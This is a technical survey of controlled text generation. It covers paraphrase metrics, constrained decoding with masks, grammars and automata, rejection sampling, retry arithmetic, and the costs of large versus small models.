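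*SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) provides a clearer test of BLEU on Quora questions. The paper compares several paraphrasing systems without asking any of them for a particular structure. One is its own system, also called SMCLM, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. A separate model converts each training sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, and SMCLM learns to write the sentence from that vector, so it needs no pairs of paraphrases. DiPS and the version of T5 below trained on such pairs.

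The BLEU scores here use sequences of up to three words. Closeness in meaning is measured by comparing vectors for the source and the output, and a separate model rates fluency.

| Output | BLEU | Closeness in meaning to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 36.5 | 100 | 88.4 |
| DiPS | 20.3 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| SMCLM | 15.5 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 12.2 | 84.0 | 94.3 |
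| GPT-4o mini | 8.2 | 83.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 83.6 | 95.0 |

Copying the source gives the best BLEU score by far, because two people who ask the same question on Quora often use many of the same words. DiPS has more than twice GPT-4o mini's BLEU score, although its questions are less fluent and much further from the source in meaning. The two GPT models have the lowest BLEU scores, but their questions are about as close to the source in meaning as those of the fine-tuned T5. A low BLEU score on this kind of data is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT lost the meaning of its sources in 2023.

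Scores also depend on where the references come from. GPT-4o mini's BLEU score rose to 47.6 and SMCLM's fell to 9.8 on a set of news texts with reference paraphrases written by ChatGPT. Longer texts and more references per item generally raise BLEU, and copying also scored higher there, at 54.1. But GPT-4o mini's score rose from less than a quarter of the copying score on Quora questions to almost nine tenths on the news texts. A model scores higher when the references come from a similar model, just as AESOP scores higher when the references resemble its training data.

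Perełkiewicz and colleagues also report a score that needs no reference. If M is the closeness in meaning between source and output, and O is their word overlap, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

score = 3 / (2/M + 1/(1 − O))

A copy scores zero because its O is 1. On this measure GPT-4o mini beat SMCLM on all three datasets, with 87.4 against 84.8 on Quora questions, 86.9 against 85.0 on image captions and 83.1 against 78.4 on news, although SMCLM had the higher BLEU scores on the questions and captions. Nobody has published such scores for AESOP and ChatGPT on the 2023 task, so it is unclear which kept the meaning better.

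This objection does not apply to the distance to the exemplar, which ignores word choice completely, but that measure has smaller faults. AESOP trained on pruned trees, so it had learned exactly which features of a sentence would count. The exemplar prompt did not specify that only the top of the tree mattered, and copying smaller details would not have improved ChatGPT's score. A punctuation mark also counts as much as a clause. One of the trees that Sun and colleagues print has no full stop, so a sentence that matched it except for a final full stop could be one edit away.

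The references are not perfect either. Sun and colleagues say that AESOP had "ground-truth syntactic control", which might mean that it received the reference's structure. Its outputs were closer to the exemplars than to the references, however, so it probably received the exemplar's. On ParaNMT-small the two distances were 0.5 and 0.9, and tree edit distance obeys the triangle inequality:

distance(exemplar, reference) ≥ 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

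The references themselves therefore miss the required structure by at least 0.4 edits on average. AESOP's 0.5 may be about as good as the references, but a full stop or a comma is unlikely to explain all of ChatGPT's 1.2. AESOP's structural lead is even clearer on QQPPos, where ChatGPT was more than one edit further from the required structure than AESOP.

### Later tests of sentence structure

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 paraphrase experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how well a current frontier model would do. ChatGPT's result may no longer hold, because models have improved greatly on keyword lists since 2023.

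Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, came closest to repeating the task. They could not obtain the original data and code, so they rebuilt the paraphrase test from QQPPos and ran it on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. An output passes only if a classifier accepts it as a paraphrase of the source and a parser finds exactly the requested structure, so the scoring does not rely on word overlap.

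After each failure, a program showed the model what structure it had produced and whether the sentence was still a paraphrase. Llama 2 had 10 attempts and Llama 3 had 20. Bezalel and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to use such feedback better, with the best score in a conversation as the reward. Across five rebuilt tasks, including paraphrasing, this raised average success from 68.8 to 73.7 percent for Llama 2 and from 86.3 to 92.8 percent for Llama 3. The averages include easier tasks such as writing reviews, so success on paraphrasing alone may have been lower.

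Training Llama 3 on single attempts without feedback helped only with word counts, not with paraphrases. A parser's report on a failed sentence seems to help the way an exact word count does, and a model that can run code could get such a report without special training.

Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, tested GPT-4 on a stricter structure. They parsed 301 sentences from the same ParaNMT-based collection and replaced every word with a question mark. GPT-4 had to write a sentence that fitted the full tree, but it could write about anything because there was no source sentence. The figures are percentages of sentences.

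| Prompt | Right number of words | Right tree, ignoring labels | Right tree and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 42.1 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Five examples | 43.4 | 25.2 | 19.5 |
| One example that is a correct answer | 65.9 | 44.4 | 31.8 |

When the prompt did not include a correct answer, more than half of GPT-4's sentences had the wrong number of words and so could not match the full tree, even though the trees averaged only 8.5 words. GPT-4 often added an adjective, an adverb or a comma. For example, one tree fit "There is always a chance", but GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has one adjective too many. When the prompt had no example, about 42 percent of the sentences of the right length matched the tree and its labels, so a good part of the difficulty was counting.

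In the last row, GPT-4 could have been right every time by copying the example, and Xefteri and colleagues find it surprising that it didn't. But the prompt asked for a new sentence, which may be why GPT-4 didn't repeat the example. The other rows are better evidence of what it could do. Their scores can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's from 2023, because a full tree fixes the sentence's length and a pruned tree doesn't.

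### Named changes and numerical targets

A user can also name the change they want without supplying an exemplar or a tree. In *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for ten kinds of change and had 15 people judge 500 results. Each prompt gave the name and definition of the change. The table shows some of the success rates.

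| Requested change | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Change the order of words | 82 |
| Change how the sentence expresses its meaning | 82 |
| Replace a word with one of similar meaning | 78 |
| Change a word's form, such as "smiling" to "smiled" | 46 |
| Change which clauses depend on others | 38 |
| Switch between a single word and a longer construction | 34 |

Changing which clauses depend on others is the most similar of these tasks to matching a pruned tree, and it is among the hardest. Each rate is based on only 50 paraphrases, and one person judged most of them, so small differences between rates are unreliable. The gap between 82 and 38 percent is too large to be explained by the small sample or the reliance on one judge.

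When ChatGPT failed, it made a different change from the one requested in 60 percent of cases and returned the sentence unchanged in 21 percent. Only 17 percent of the failures altered the meaning. These human judgements suggest that ChatGPT usually kept the meaning of a sentence even when it got the structure wrong, which supports the case against BLEU.

ChatGPT succeeded most often when asked to reason before answering, at 69 percent across all ten changes, compared with 63 percent when given five examples and 61 percent when given only the instruction. A single example lowered the rate to 55 percent. But when Meier and colleagues had people rank only the successful paraphrases, those written from five examples came first and those written after reasoning came in the lower half. Focusing on the grammatical rule may have made the sentences less natural.

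Meier and colleagues also used the rankings to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to prefer the paraphrases that people had ranked higher. Its success rate rose to 34 percent, from 14 percent for the base model. On changes to dependent clauses, the rate rose from 10 to 50 percent, though there were only ten sentences for each kind of change. Ordinary fine-tuning on existing paraphrases had lowered the overall rate to 11 percent, perhaps because those paraphrases usually combine several changes and so give few examples of any one change by itself.

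Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Linguistic Tuning for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, specified paraphrases with 40 numerical targets, such as sentence length, word frequency and the number of clauses, instead of named changes. Their model, LingConv, adds the targets to the internal state from which a small version of T5 starts generating text. A second step repeatedly adjusts the input to bring the output closer to the targets, and accepts an adjustment only if a classifier still classifies the meaning as unchanged.

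In the main test, the targets came from a real paraphrase of the source. Llama 3 70B had an average squared error of 2.17, against 0.52 for LingConv. An unchanged copy of the source had an error of 0.96, so Llama 3's rewrites were further from the targets than the source itself was. This result looks worse than it is, because a real paraphrase usually resembles its source in length and grammar, so copying does well and any free rewriting raises the error.

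Elgaar and Amiri therefore ran a harder test, with targets from an unrelated sentence. On the grammatical targets, copying had an error of 8.87, Llama 3 had 8.37 and LingConv had 2.31. Llama 3 thus reduced the error by about 6 percent and LingConv by 74 percent, with similar scores for keeping the meaning. However, LingConv had trained on these 40 numbers, and few people would put such a list in a prompt. The test shows how much a small model can gain from training on a precise grammatical scale, but it is weaker evidence of how well Llama 3 would follow an ordinary request, such as to put the reason before the result.

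## Enforcing constraints during decoding

A small model can meet constraints that a much larger prompted model misses if software controls which tokens the small model may choose. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with a 7-billion-parameter model. In a story-editing test, the model met every phrase and length constraint, while GPT-4, working from a prompt, met between 20 and 60 percent.

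### The chance of finishing correctly

For a constraint C, the definition of conditional probability gives

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C) = p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · P(C | x₁, …, xᵢ) / P(C | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · P(C | x₁, …, xᵢ)

The first factor is the token's ordinary probability. The second is the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint if the model chooses this token and then continues as usual.

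Suppose a sentence must have exactly five words and begins "The hotel was very". The next word might be "clean", with a probability of 0.3, or "well", with a probability of 0.1. The model would end the sentence right after "clean" 60 percent of the time, but right after "well" only 1 percent of the time, because it would usually add a word such as "kept". Multiplying each word's probability by the chance that the sentence ends there gives 0.18 for "clean" and 0.001 for "well", so "clean" becomes 180 times as likely as "well" instead of three times.

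The model computes the first factor anyway. The second is a sum over all the continuations that meet the constraint:

P(C | x₁, …, xᵢ) = Σ p(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations. A language model offers no general shortcut for calculating the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. Practical methods therefore replace this probability with something easier to calculate.

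### Grammar masking and JSON

The simplest replacement is 1 if any valid continuation exists and 0 if none does. The decoder then removes every token that leaves no valid continuation and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as in the earlier example of the word "bad". This method, called masking, would prevent the stray formatting marks that spoiled much of the JSON in Zhan and colleagues' prompting test. For example, if the output must look like `{"x": 7}`, with any whole number in place of 7, only an opening brace can come first. Once the number has begun, only another digit or the closing brace can follow.

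JSON objects can contain other objects, so the software describes them with a context-free grammar, a set of rules in which a symbol can expand into other symbols, including itself. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check a whole vocabulary against such a grammar quickly. For most tokens, the current position in the grammar determines whether they are valid, so the software can store those answers and reuse them. Only a few tokens need a check against the earlier text. When a model calls tools, the software lets it write freely until it names a tool, then switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments. The checking and switching together add almost no delay.

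Masking distorts the model's probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits at random, so that each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. An undistorted sampler would produce each of these 17 equally often. Masking allows either digit at the first step, with probability 1/2 each, and after a 0 it allows only more zeros. The string 00000 therefore appears half the time, while each string that starts with 1 still has probability 1/32.

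In ordinary prose, this distortion can produce very awkward text. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a sentence had to end with "in the park". Guidance, a masking tool, produced a sentence ending "an heavily secured.in the park", because the mask did not steer the earlier words toward the required ending. Their own method, which estimates the second factor, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

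A masked text can also reach the token limit before it is complete. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model can keep opening braces, each of them valid, until no tokens remain. In their function-calling test, 95.3 to 99.2 percent of masked outputs met the constraint, depending on the format and the number of texts generated in parallel. A stricter mask, which also checks that enough tokens remain to finish, raised this to 100 percent. Generation took 1.08 times as long with the ordinary mask as without one, and 1.10 times as long with the stricter mask.

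Researchers disagree about whether masking makes answers less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it cannot do so under certain conditions. The reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the mask must allow the correct answer. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t of the correct answer, which is T tokens long, then

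P(correct with masking) = P(correct without masking) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

No Zₜ is greater than 1, so masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer. None of the valid binary strings became less likely, for example. The distortion arises because some valid strings gain more probability than others.

In the proof, a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, so some of the benefit comes from better formatting. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a second model extracted the final answer from Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning, and masking the extracted answer raised accuracy from 60.7 to 66.1 percent.

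*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite effect. With the request for JSON already in the prompt, enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The proof assumes that the grammar leaves a model's reasoning unchanged, so both results can be right if the grammar changed it here. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how this can happen in small models. A model may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid format forces those steps into fields designed for other software. The output can then be valid JSON with a wrong answer.

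### An automaton for exactly five words

A deterministic finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a text one token at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. For an exact word count, the state can be the number of words begun so far. Many models' tokens include the space before a word, so " house" begins a new word, while "house" can continue "court" to make "courthouse". An automaton for exactly five words then works as follows:

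| Words begun | A token begins a word | A token continues a word or adds punctuation | The text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Add one | No change | Reject |
| 5 | Reject | No change | Accept |

For "The courthouse closed at noon.", the word count goes to 1 at "The" and 2 at " court", stays at 2 for "house", and reaches 5 at " noon". The full stop doesn't change the count, and the text can end. Countdown markers also make the count explicit, but they depend on the model following them, whereas here the software enforces the count.

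*Ctrl-G*, the code for Zhang and colleagues' method, builds a word-counting automaton from a model's list of tokens and a minimum and maximum number of words. Setting both to five requires exactly five words. An automaton for the phrase "gets cold" needs three states: nothing matched yet, "gets" just written, and the whole phrase written. The code can also combine constraints by tracking a state for each and accepting a text only if every automaton accepts it.

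An automaton and a mask can guarantee that a sentence has five words, but they don't make it sound finished. After "The hotel was very", the mask would allow "well" at its ordinary probability and then force the sentence to end.

### How Ctrl-G looks ahead

Ctrl-G estimates the second factor with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text. This model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces tokens with fixed probabilities. Only the current state affects what comes next, so Ctrl-G can add up the probabilities of the continuations without listing them.

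Let A(t, z, s) be the chance that the finished text will be acceptable if, after t tokens, the hidden Markov model is in state z and the automaton in state s. At the last position, A is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it does not. The software then works backwards:

A(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(w | z′) · A(t + 1, z′, s′)

The sum covers every next hidden state z′ and every token w, and s′ is the state the automaton reaches by reading w. For a text of n tokens, the amount of computation is proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states. As the language model writes, Ctrl-G averages these values over the hidden states that could have produced the text so far, then multiplies the result by the language model's probability for each token.

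Any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy gets a probability of exactly zero. The text is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the constraint no matter how closely the hidden Markov model approximates the language model, although a poor approximation can make the text less natural.

For the story-editing test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model TULU2 to continue stories and sampled 5 million texts from it. They then trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters on these texts. This second model needs no further training when the constraint changes.

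### A 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4

The test had 800 items, based on stories that people had written with GPT-3.5. In half of the items, the model had to continue a story, and in the other half, it had to insert text between two given passages. The text might have to include one to three given phrases, stay within a word-count range with an upper limit of at most 32, do both, or do neither. For each item, three crowdworkers who did not know the constraints rated the quality of the texts from 1 to 5. In the table, a text is usable if it scored above 3 and met the constraints, which Ctrl-G's texts always did.

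| Task and constraint | GPT-4 success (%) | GPT-4 quality | Ctrl-G quality | GPT-4 usable (%) | Ctrl-G usable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, none | – | 4.48 | 4.13 | – | – |
| Continuation, phrases | 56 | 4.44 | 3.98 | 56 | 89 |
| Continuation, length | 55 | 4.44 | 4.27 | 55 | 97 |
| Continuation, both | 59 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 57 | 90 |
| Insertion, none | – | 3.79 | 3.77 | – | – |
| Insertion, phrases | 60 | 3.33 | 3.56 | 41 | 76 |
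| Insertion, length | 20 | 3.53 | 3.73 | 17 | 78 |
| Insertion, both | 27 | 3.10 | 3.59 | 14 | 82 |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations in every setting, but too many of them broke the constraints. Ctrl-G's insertions were about as good as GPT-4's without a constraint and better with one. An insertion has to lead into existing text, and Ctrl-G includes that text in the constraint, so it steers towards the text from the first word. With only a prompt, TULU2 met both constraints in 1 percent of continuations and 3 percent of insertions, so the decoding method was clearly responsible for Ctrl-G's success rate.

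Zhang and colleagues generated 128 candidates per item with every system and kept the most probable one. They did not check the candidates against the constraints, though a program could easily have done so. Choosing only among GPT-4's passing candidates would probably have raised its success rate a lot. The comparison therefore shows that Ctrl-G beats a prompt, but not that it beats a prompt combined with a checker. The crowdworkers also agreed only moderately on how to rank the texts, with a coefficient of 0.449, where 1 is complete agreement.

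### The cost of looking ahead

Hidden Markov models slow generation far more than masks do. In Dang and colleagues' function-calling test, generation took 3.1 times as long as normal with the smallest hidden Markov model and 10.2 times as long with the largest. Building one took a few hours on a graphics processor.

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, estimates the second factor for a grammar with less computation. The masking software already tracks its position in the grammar, so a small model can use that position and the candidate token to predict whether the finished output will be valid. The small model is trained on data from 1,000 ordinary outputs for each grammar. On average, SHIM's output distribution was four to five times closer to the undistorted one than masking's. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, compared with up to 20 times as long for methods that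 correct the distortion by repeated sampling.

The size of the automaton can also be a problem. Suppose the tenth token from the end must be a keyword. Because the text could end after any token, a deterministic automaton has to track which of the last ten tokens were keywords, which takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several possibilities at once, needs only about ten.

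In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) developed NFA-LM, a method for these smaller automata. They tested it on 500 constraints from families that need very large deterministic automata, with a limit of 256 seconds per text. GPT-5.6 Luna rated quality from 1 to 4 only for texts that met their constraints.

| Model and method | Success (%) | Average time (s) | Quality |
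|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt | 61.2 | 1.9 | 2.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, prompt | 45.4 | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, masking | 100 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, Ctrl-G | 43.4 | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, NFA-LM | 100 | 28.5 | 2.48 |

The small Gemma model met every constraint with masking or NFA-LM, while a much newer model than GPT-4, given only a prompt, missed almost two in five. Masking was fast but produced the lowest-quality text. In one example, a masked model finished a good sentence, wrote "end" dozens of times, and added the last required word just before the limit. Ctrl-G scored low because it ran out of time or memory, so its score doesn't apply to simple constraints such as word counts, whose automata are small.

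A finite automaton can't describe nested formats such as JSON unless the nesting depth is limited. Maene and Van den Broeck extended the use of hidden Markov models to a common class of grammars. An exact calculation would take time proportional to the cube of the text's length, so their method, CTRL-CFG, looks ahead only a fixed distance.

### Rejection sampling with a trained proposal

Rejection sampling avoids the second factor altogether, because the model writes complete texts until one passes the checker. If P(y) is the model's probability for a text y and V(y) is the checker's verdict, accepted texts follow the distribution

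g(y) = P(y) · V(y) / Z

where Z is the share of ordinary outputs that pass. The valid texts keep their original proportions, so there is no distortion. The average number of attempts is 1/Z, which is in the hundreds for both of the earlier examples, the required word "amazing" and the positive story endings.

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of attempts with a method called GUARD. They trained a second version of the model, the proposal, to imitate g, and applied rejection sampling to its outputs. The acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416 for "amazing" and from 0.005 to 0.306 for positive endings, so a valid text took on average about 2.4 attempts in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

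A faster proposal could still distort the results. If D measures how far one distribution is from another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

D(g, proposal) = D(g, accepted texts) − log(acceptance rate)

The first term on the right measures the remaining distortion, and the second accounts for rejected attempts. Neither term can be negative, so bringing the proposal closer to g lowers the upper bound on both.

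Training starts slowly when almost no text satisfies the constraint, so Kim and colleagues began with a version of the model that had the constraint in its prompt. Prompting without training also gave a high acceptance rate, but it made the texts more alike and moved "amazing" towards the beginning. The average similarity in meaning between texts was 0.488 with prompting, 0.372 with GUARD and 0.365 under g.

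Kim and colleagues prove that training alone cannot match g for every constraint, assuming P ≠ NP (that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find). For example, a model might write a puzzle followed by a solution, with a checker that accepts only correct solutions. To match g, the model would have to write only solvable puzzles, so it would have to distinguish them from unsolvable ones before trying to solve them.

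GUARD works with any checker, including a sentiment classifier that no automaton could replace. But GUARD requires separate training for each new constraint, while Ctrl-G only needs a new automaton.

### Diffusion models and document structure

Sun and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models that don't write strictly from left to right might be better at satisfying hard constraints. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in many positions at once over several rounds. It could therefore fill in a later heading before it finishes the section above.

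Barbour and Zhan (2026), in *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, tested how well two models followed format constraints on 50 scientific prompts. Each answer needed five headings in order, a set number of bullet points in most sections, no repetition and an end marker. The diffusion model WeDLM-8B included every heading in 66 percent of its answers, compared with 56 percent for Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right model from the same family. But WeDLM-8B wrote the end marker in only 26 percent of its answers, compared with 56 percent for Qwen3-8B.

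Barbour and Zhan conclude that diffusion models tend to preserve the overall structure better. The evidence is thin, because the 10-point gap amounts to five answers and could easily be due to chance. At 0.6 billion parameters, the left-to-right model and both diffusion models each included all the headings 32 percent of the time.

The models differed more when they criticised and rewrote their answers. WeDLM-8B's success rate on headings rose to 76 percent, while Qwen3-8B's fell to 28 percent. Every answer then had the end marker, but only because the researchers' software added it when it was missing. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct. Masking could have guaranteed the headings and the end marker for Qwen3-8B without changing the order in which it writes.

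### Why decoding cannot guarantee meaning

Automata and grammars can enforce particular words, their order, their number and their format. They cannot ensure that two sentences mean the same thing, because no one knows how to write that requirement as rules about strings. For a paraphrase of "The airport closed because a storm came", a decoder could require the words "airport", "closed" and "storm", but "The airport never closed during the storm" contains all three and contradicts the original. The same limit applies to humour, factual accuracy and tone.

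Rejection sampling can use a classifier to judge meaning, but the classifier can mistakenly accept a bad text, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. These mistakes matter most when good texts are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's outputs are faithful paraphrases with the required structure, and that the classifier accepts all of these along with 2 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 outputs, it accepts 100 good ones and 198 bad ones, so about two thirds of the accepted texts are wrong.

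## Choosing between a large general model and a small specialised one

A large general model with a checker is usually the best place to start. It needs no training, and a developer can change the constraint by rewriting the prompt. A small specialised model is worth setting up when the same constraint recurs in very many texts, or when breaking the constraint has serious consequences and the small model breaks it far less often. Most published cost comparisons concern classification, where the output is a single label, so their figures apply only loosely to writing.

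### Five questions in order

It is worth asking first whether the constraint has to be exact. The models that Zhan and colleagues tested met a range of 8 to 12 words almost twice as often as an exact count, so loosening the request may solve the problem at no cost. If the constraint has to stay as it is, five questions narrow the choice:

1. Can a program check the constraint? If so, a failed text costs only another attempt. If a classifier or a person has to judge, some bad texts will get through.
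2. Is the constraint the same in every request? A fixed constraint can justify training a model. If users bring their own constraints, a large model can at least attempt all of them.
3. How much training data is there, and how many texts will the system write? A few hundred captions a month will never repay the cost of training.
4. What does a miss cost? If one bad text can break a form or mislead a patient, the system needs enforcement during decoding or a human reader.
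5. How much does the quality of the writing matter? A small model that meets every constraint is a poor choice for an advertisement if its sentences are clumsy.

If a program can check the constraint and the volume is low, a large general model that retries after each failure is enough for most purposes.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt passes the checker with probability p, and the attempts are independent. Then

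P(at least one pass in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

average number of attempts until one passes = 1 / p

| Success rate of one attempt (%) | After three attempts (%) | After five attempts (%) | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 53 |
| 20 | 48.8 | 67.2 | 5 |
| 60 | 93.6 | 99.0 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 99.2 | 99.97 | 1.25 |

The lowest rate in the table is GPT-4.1's for exact lengths of up to 1,000 words with a plain request. At that rate, it would take about 120 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one correct text. Retrying works well for a model that usually succeeds, but for one that almost always fails, changing the method is far more efficient. Countdown markers raised GPT-4.1's rate to 94.2 percent in a single attempt.

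### Why the same prompts keep failing

These figures are optimistic because some prompts are harder than others. If pᵢ is the success rate on prompt i, then

average success after n attempts = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of its prompts and 30 percent on the other half. Its average is 60 percent, but allowing three attempts raises it only to 82.8 percent, rather than the 93.6 percent expected if every prompt had a 60 percent chance of success. Extra attempts add little on the easy prompts, and about a third of the hard ones still fail. If the model always passes on 60 percent of prompts and never on the rest, retrying does not raise the average at all.

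Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in language models that attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The average of this chance over all problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average chance that all n attempts fail is 1 / (n + 1). Nine attempts then leave 10 percent of prompts without a correct answer, whereas the simple formula with p = 0.5 gives 0.2 percent.

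Retries also help less than expected in constrained writing. Vasileva found that taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more simultaneous constraints. For a single attempt, the fitted success rate with k constraints is roughly e^(−0.376k), which falls to 50 percent at about 1.8 constraints. If the five attempts were independent, that point would move to about 5.4, a gain of more than three. The comparison is rough because the curve averages 15 models of very different ability, but such a shortfall would be expected if the same prompts fail repeatedly.

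Small models can also have trouble following output formats. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests whether models can produce random samples, and its software retries the call whenever an output is invalid. On one group of tasks, Llama 3.2 1B needed at least one retry in 68.6 percent of calls, while GPT-5.4 needed none. If every attempt failed independently at that rate, a valid sample would take about 3.2 attempts on average, but Llama 3.2 1B took 4.28.

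One can express the loss as an effective number of attempts, an idea that *UpSkill* (2026) borrows from survey sampling. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same prompt, the usual sampling formula gives

effective attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example with success rates of 90 and 30 percent, ρ is 0.375, so three attempts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. If the model always takes the most probable token, ρ is close to 1 and a retry mostly reproduces the failed text.

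Switching to another model helps less than one might hope. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests. There were 44 chains that every model failed on the first attempt and 46 that every model completed. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group. On 19 of the 44 failed chains, every model failed eight times. Programming chains are much longer than a caption request, so the overlap may be smaller in writing, but a prompt that is hard for one model is still likely to be hard for another.

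### Changing something between attempts

Retries help more when they give the model new information. In the clearest test, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Length Value Model*) asked Qwen2.5-7B for exact lengths of 32 to 1,024 tokens on a token-based version of LIFEBench. The closest of eight independent attempts missed the requested length by an average of 28.7 percent. When the model instead revised over eight rounds, seeing its previous text and how many tokens to add or delete, the average error was 14.0 percent, about half as much for the same number of calls.

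Many studies of retries can't separate these effects. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), for example, every retry included the error message, so the improvement might come from the message or just from another attempt. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) found that changing the prompt after a failure gave small models that write database queries the best balance of accuracy and cost.

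If a classifier does the checking, more attempts help only as far as the classifier can recognise a good text. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the loss as

gap = share of prompts with a good text among the attempts − share for which the checker selects a good one

Suppose at least one of ten attempts is good for 90 percent of prompts, but the classifier selects a good one for only 70 percent. A better classifier would then help more than an eleventh attempt.

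### Measured running costs

Small models need far less memory than large ones, but they are not always faster. Lorandi and Belz measured memory use and speed for the systems in their 2025 re-test. The times below are in seconds per text, and a dash means the system can't control that attribute or nobody ran it on that task.

| System | Memory (GB) | Sentiment | Topic | Keywords | Sentiment and topic |
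|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBART | 2.1 | – | – | 0.05 | – |
| Prior CTG | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.31 | – | 3.46 |
| DisCup | 5.0 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| GeDi | 9.4 | 2.84 | 3.15 | – | – |
| PPLM | 1.5 | 37.42 | 11.71 | – | 14.58 |
| BOLT | 3.7 | 22.80 | – | 288.69 | – |
| Falcon 40B, zero-shot | 83.6 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA2 70B, zero-shot | 137.9 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.01 | 1.93 |

Prior CTG controlled sentiment about five times as fast as LLaMA2 and used a twentieth of the memory. PPLM used even less memory but took almost 20 times as long as LLaMA2, because it recalculates how to steer the text as it writes. BOLT needed nearly five minutes to write each text that had to include keywords. At that speed, 1,000 texts would take more than three days, while CBART would finish them in under a minute.

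Some of these differences grow when failed attempts are counted. If retries were independent, the average time per passing text would be the time per attempt divided by the success rate. For LLaMA2 on keywords, that is 2.01 seconds / 0.276, or about 7.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for CBART, which never missed a keyword. The comparison still favours some of the small systems, because they wrote at most 20 tokens while the prompted models could write 100.

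The range of tasks a system can handle matters as much as its speed. A company that used CBART for keywords would need another system for sentiment, whereas LLaMA2 attempted every task at almost the same speed. Prior CTG could control sentiment and topic together, but this took ten times as long as controlling either one alone and was slower than using LLaMA2.

### When training pays for itself

The total cost of a system that writes N texts is roughly

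total cost = F + N · (c + m · (1 − S))

where F is the one-off cost of data and training, c the cost of writing and checking one text, m the cost of a miss, and S the success rate after any retries. A small model usually has a high F and a low c. It is the cheaper choice once N is large enough.

A study at Walmart gives figures for every term except m. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey answers into 16 classes with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model and with GPT-3.5. The labelled data for RoBERTa cost an estimated $11,000, while GPT-3.5 needed no training and cost $16 per 10,000 answers. Leaving aside RoBERTa's small running cost, the labels would pay for themselves after

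11,000 / 0.0016 ≈ 6.9 million answers

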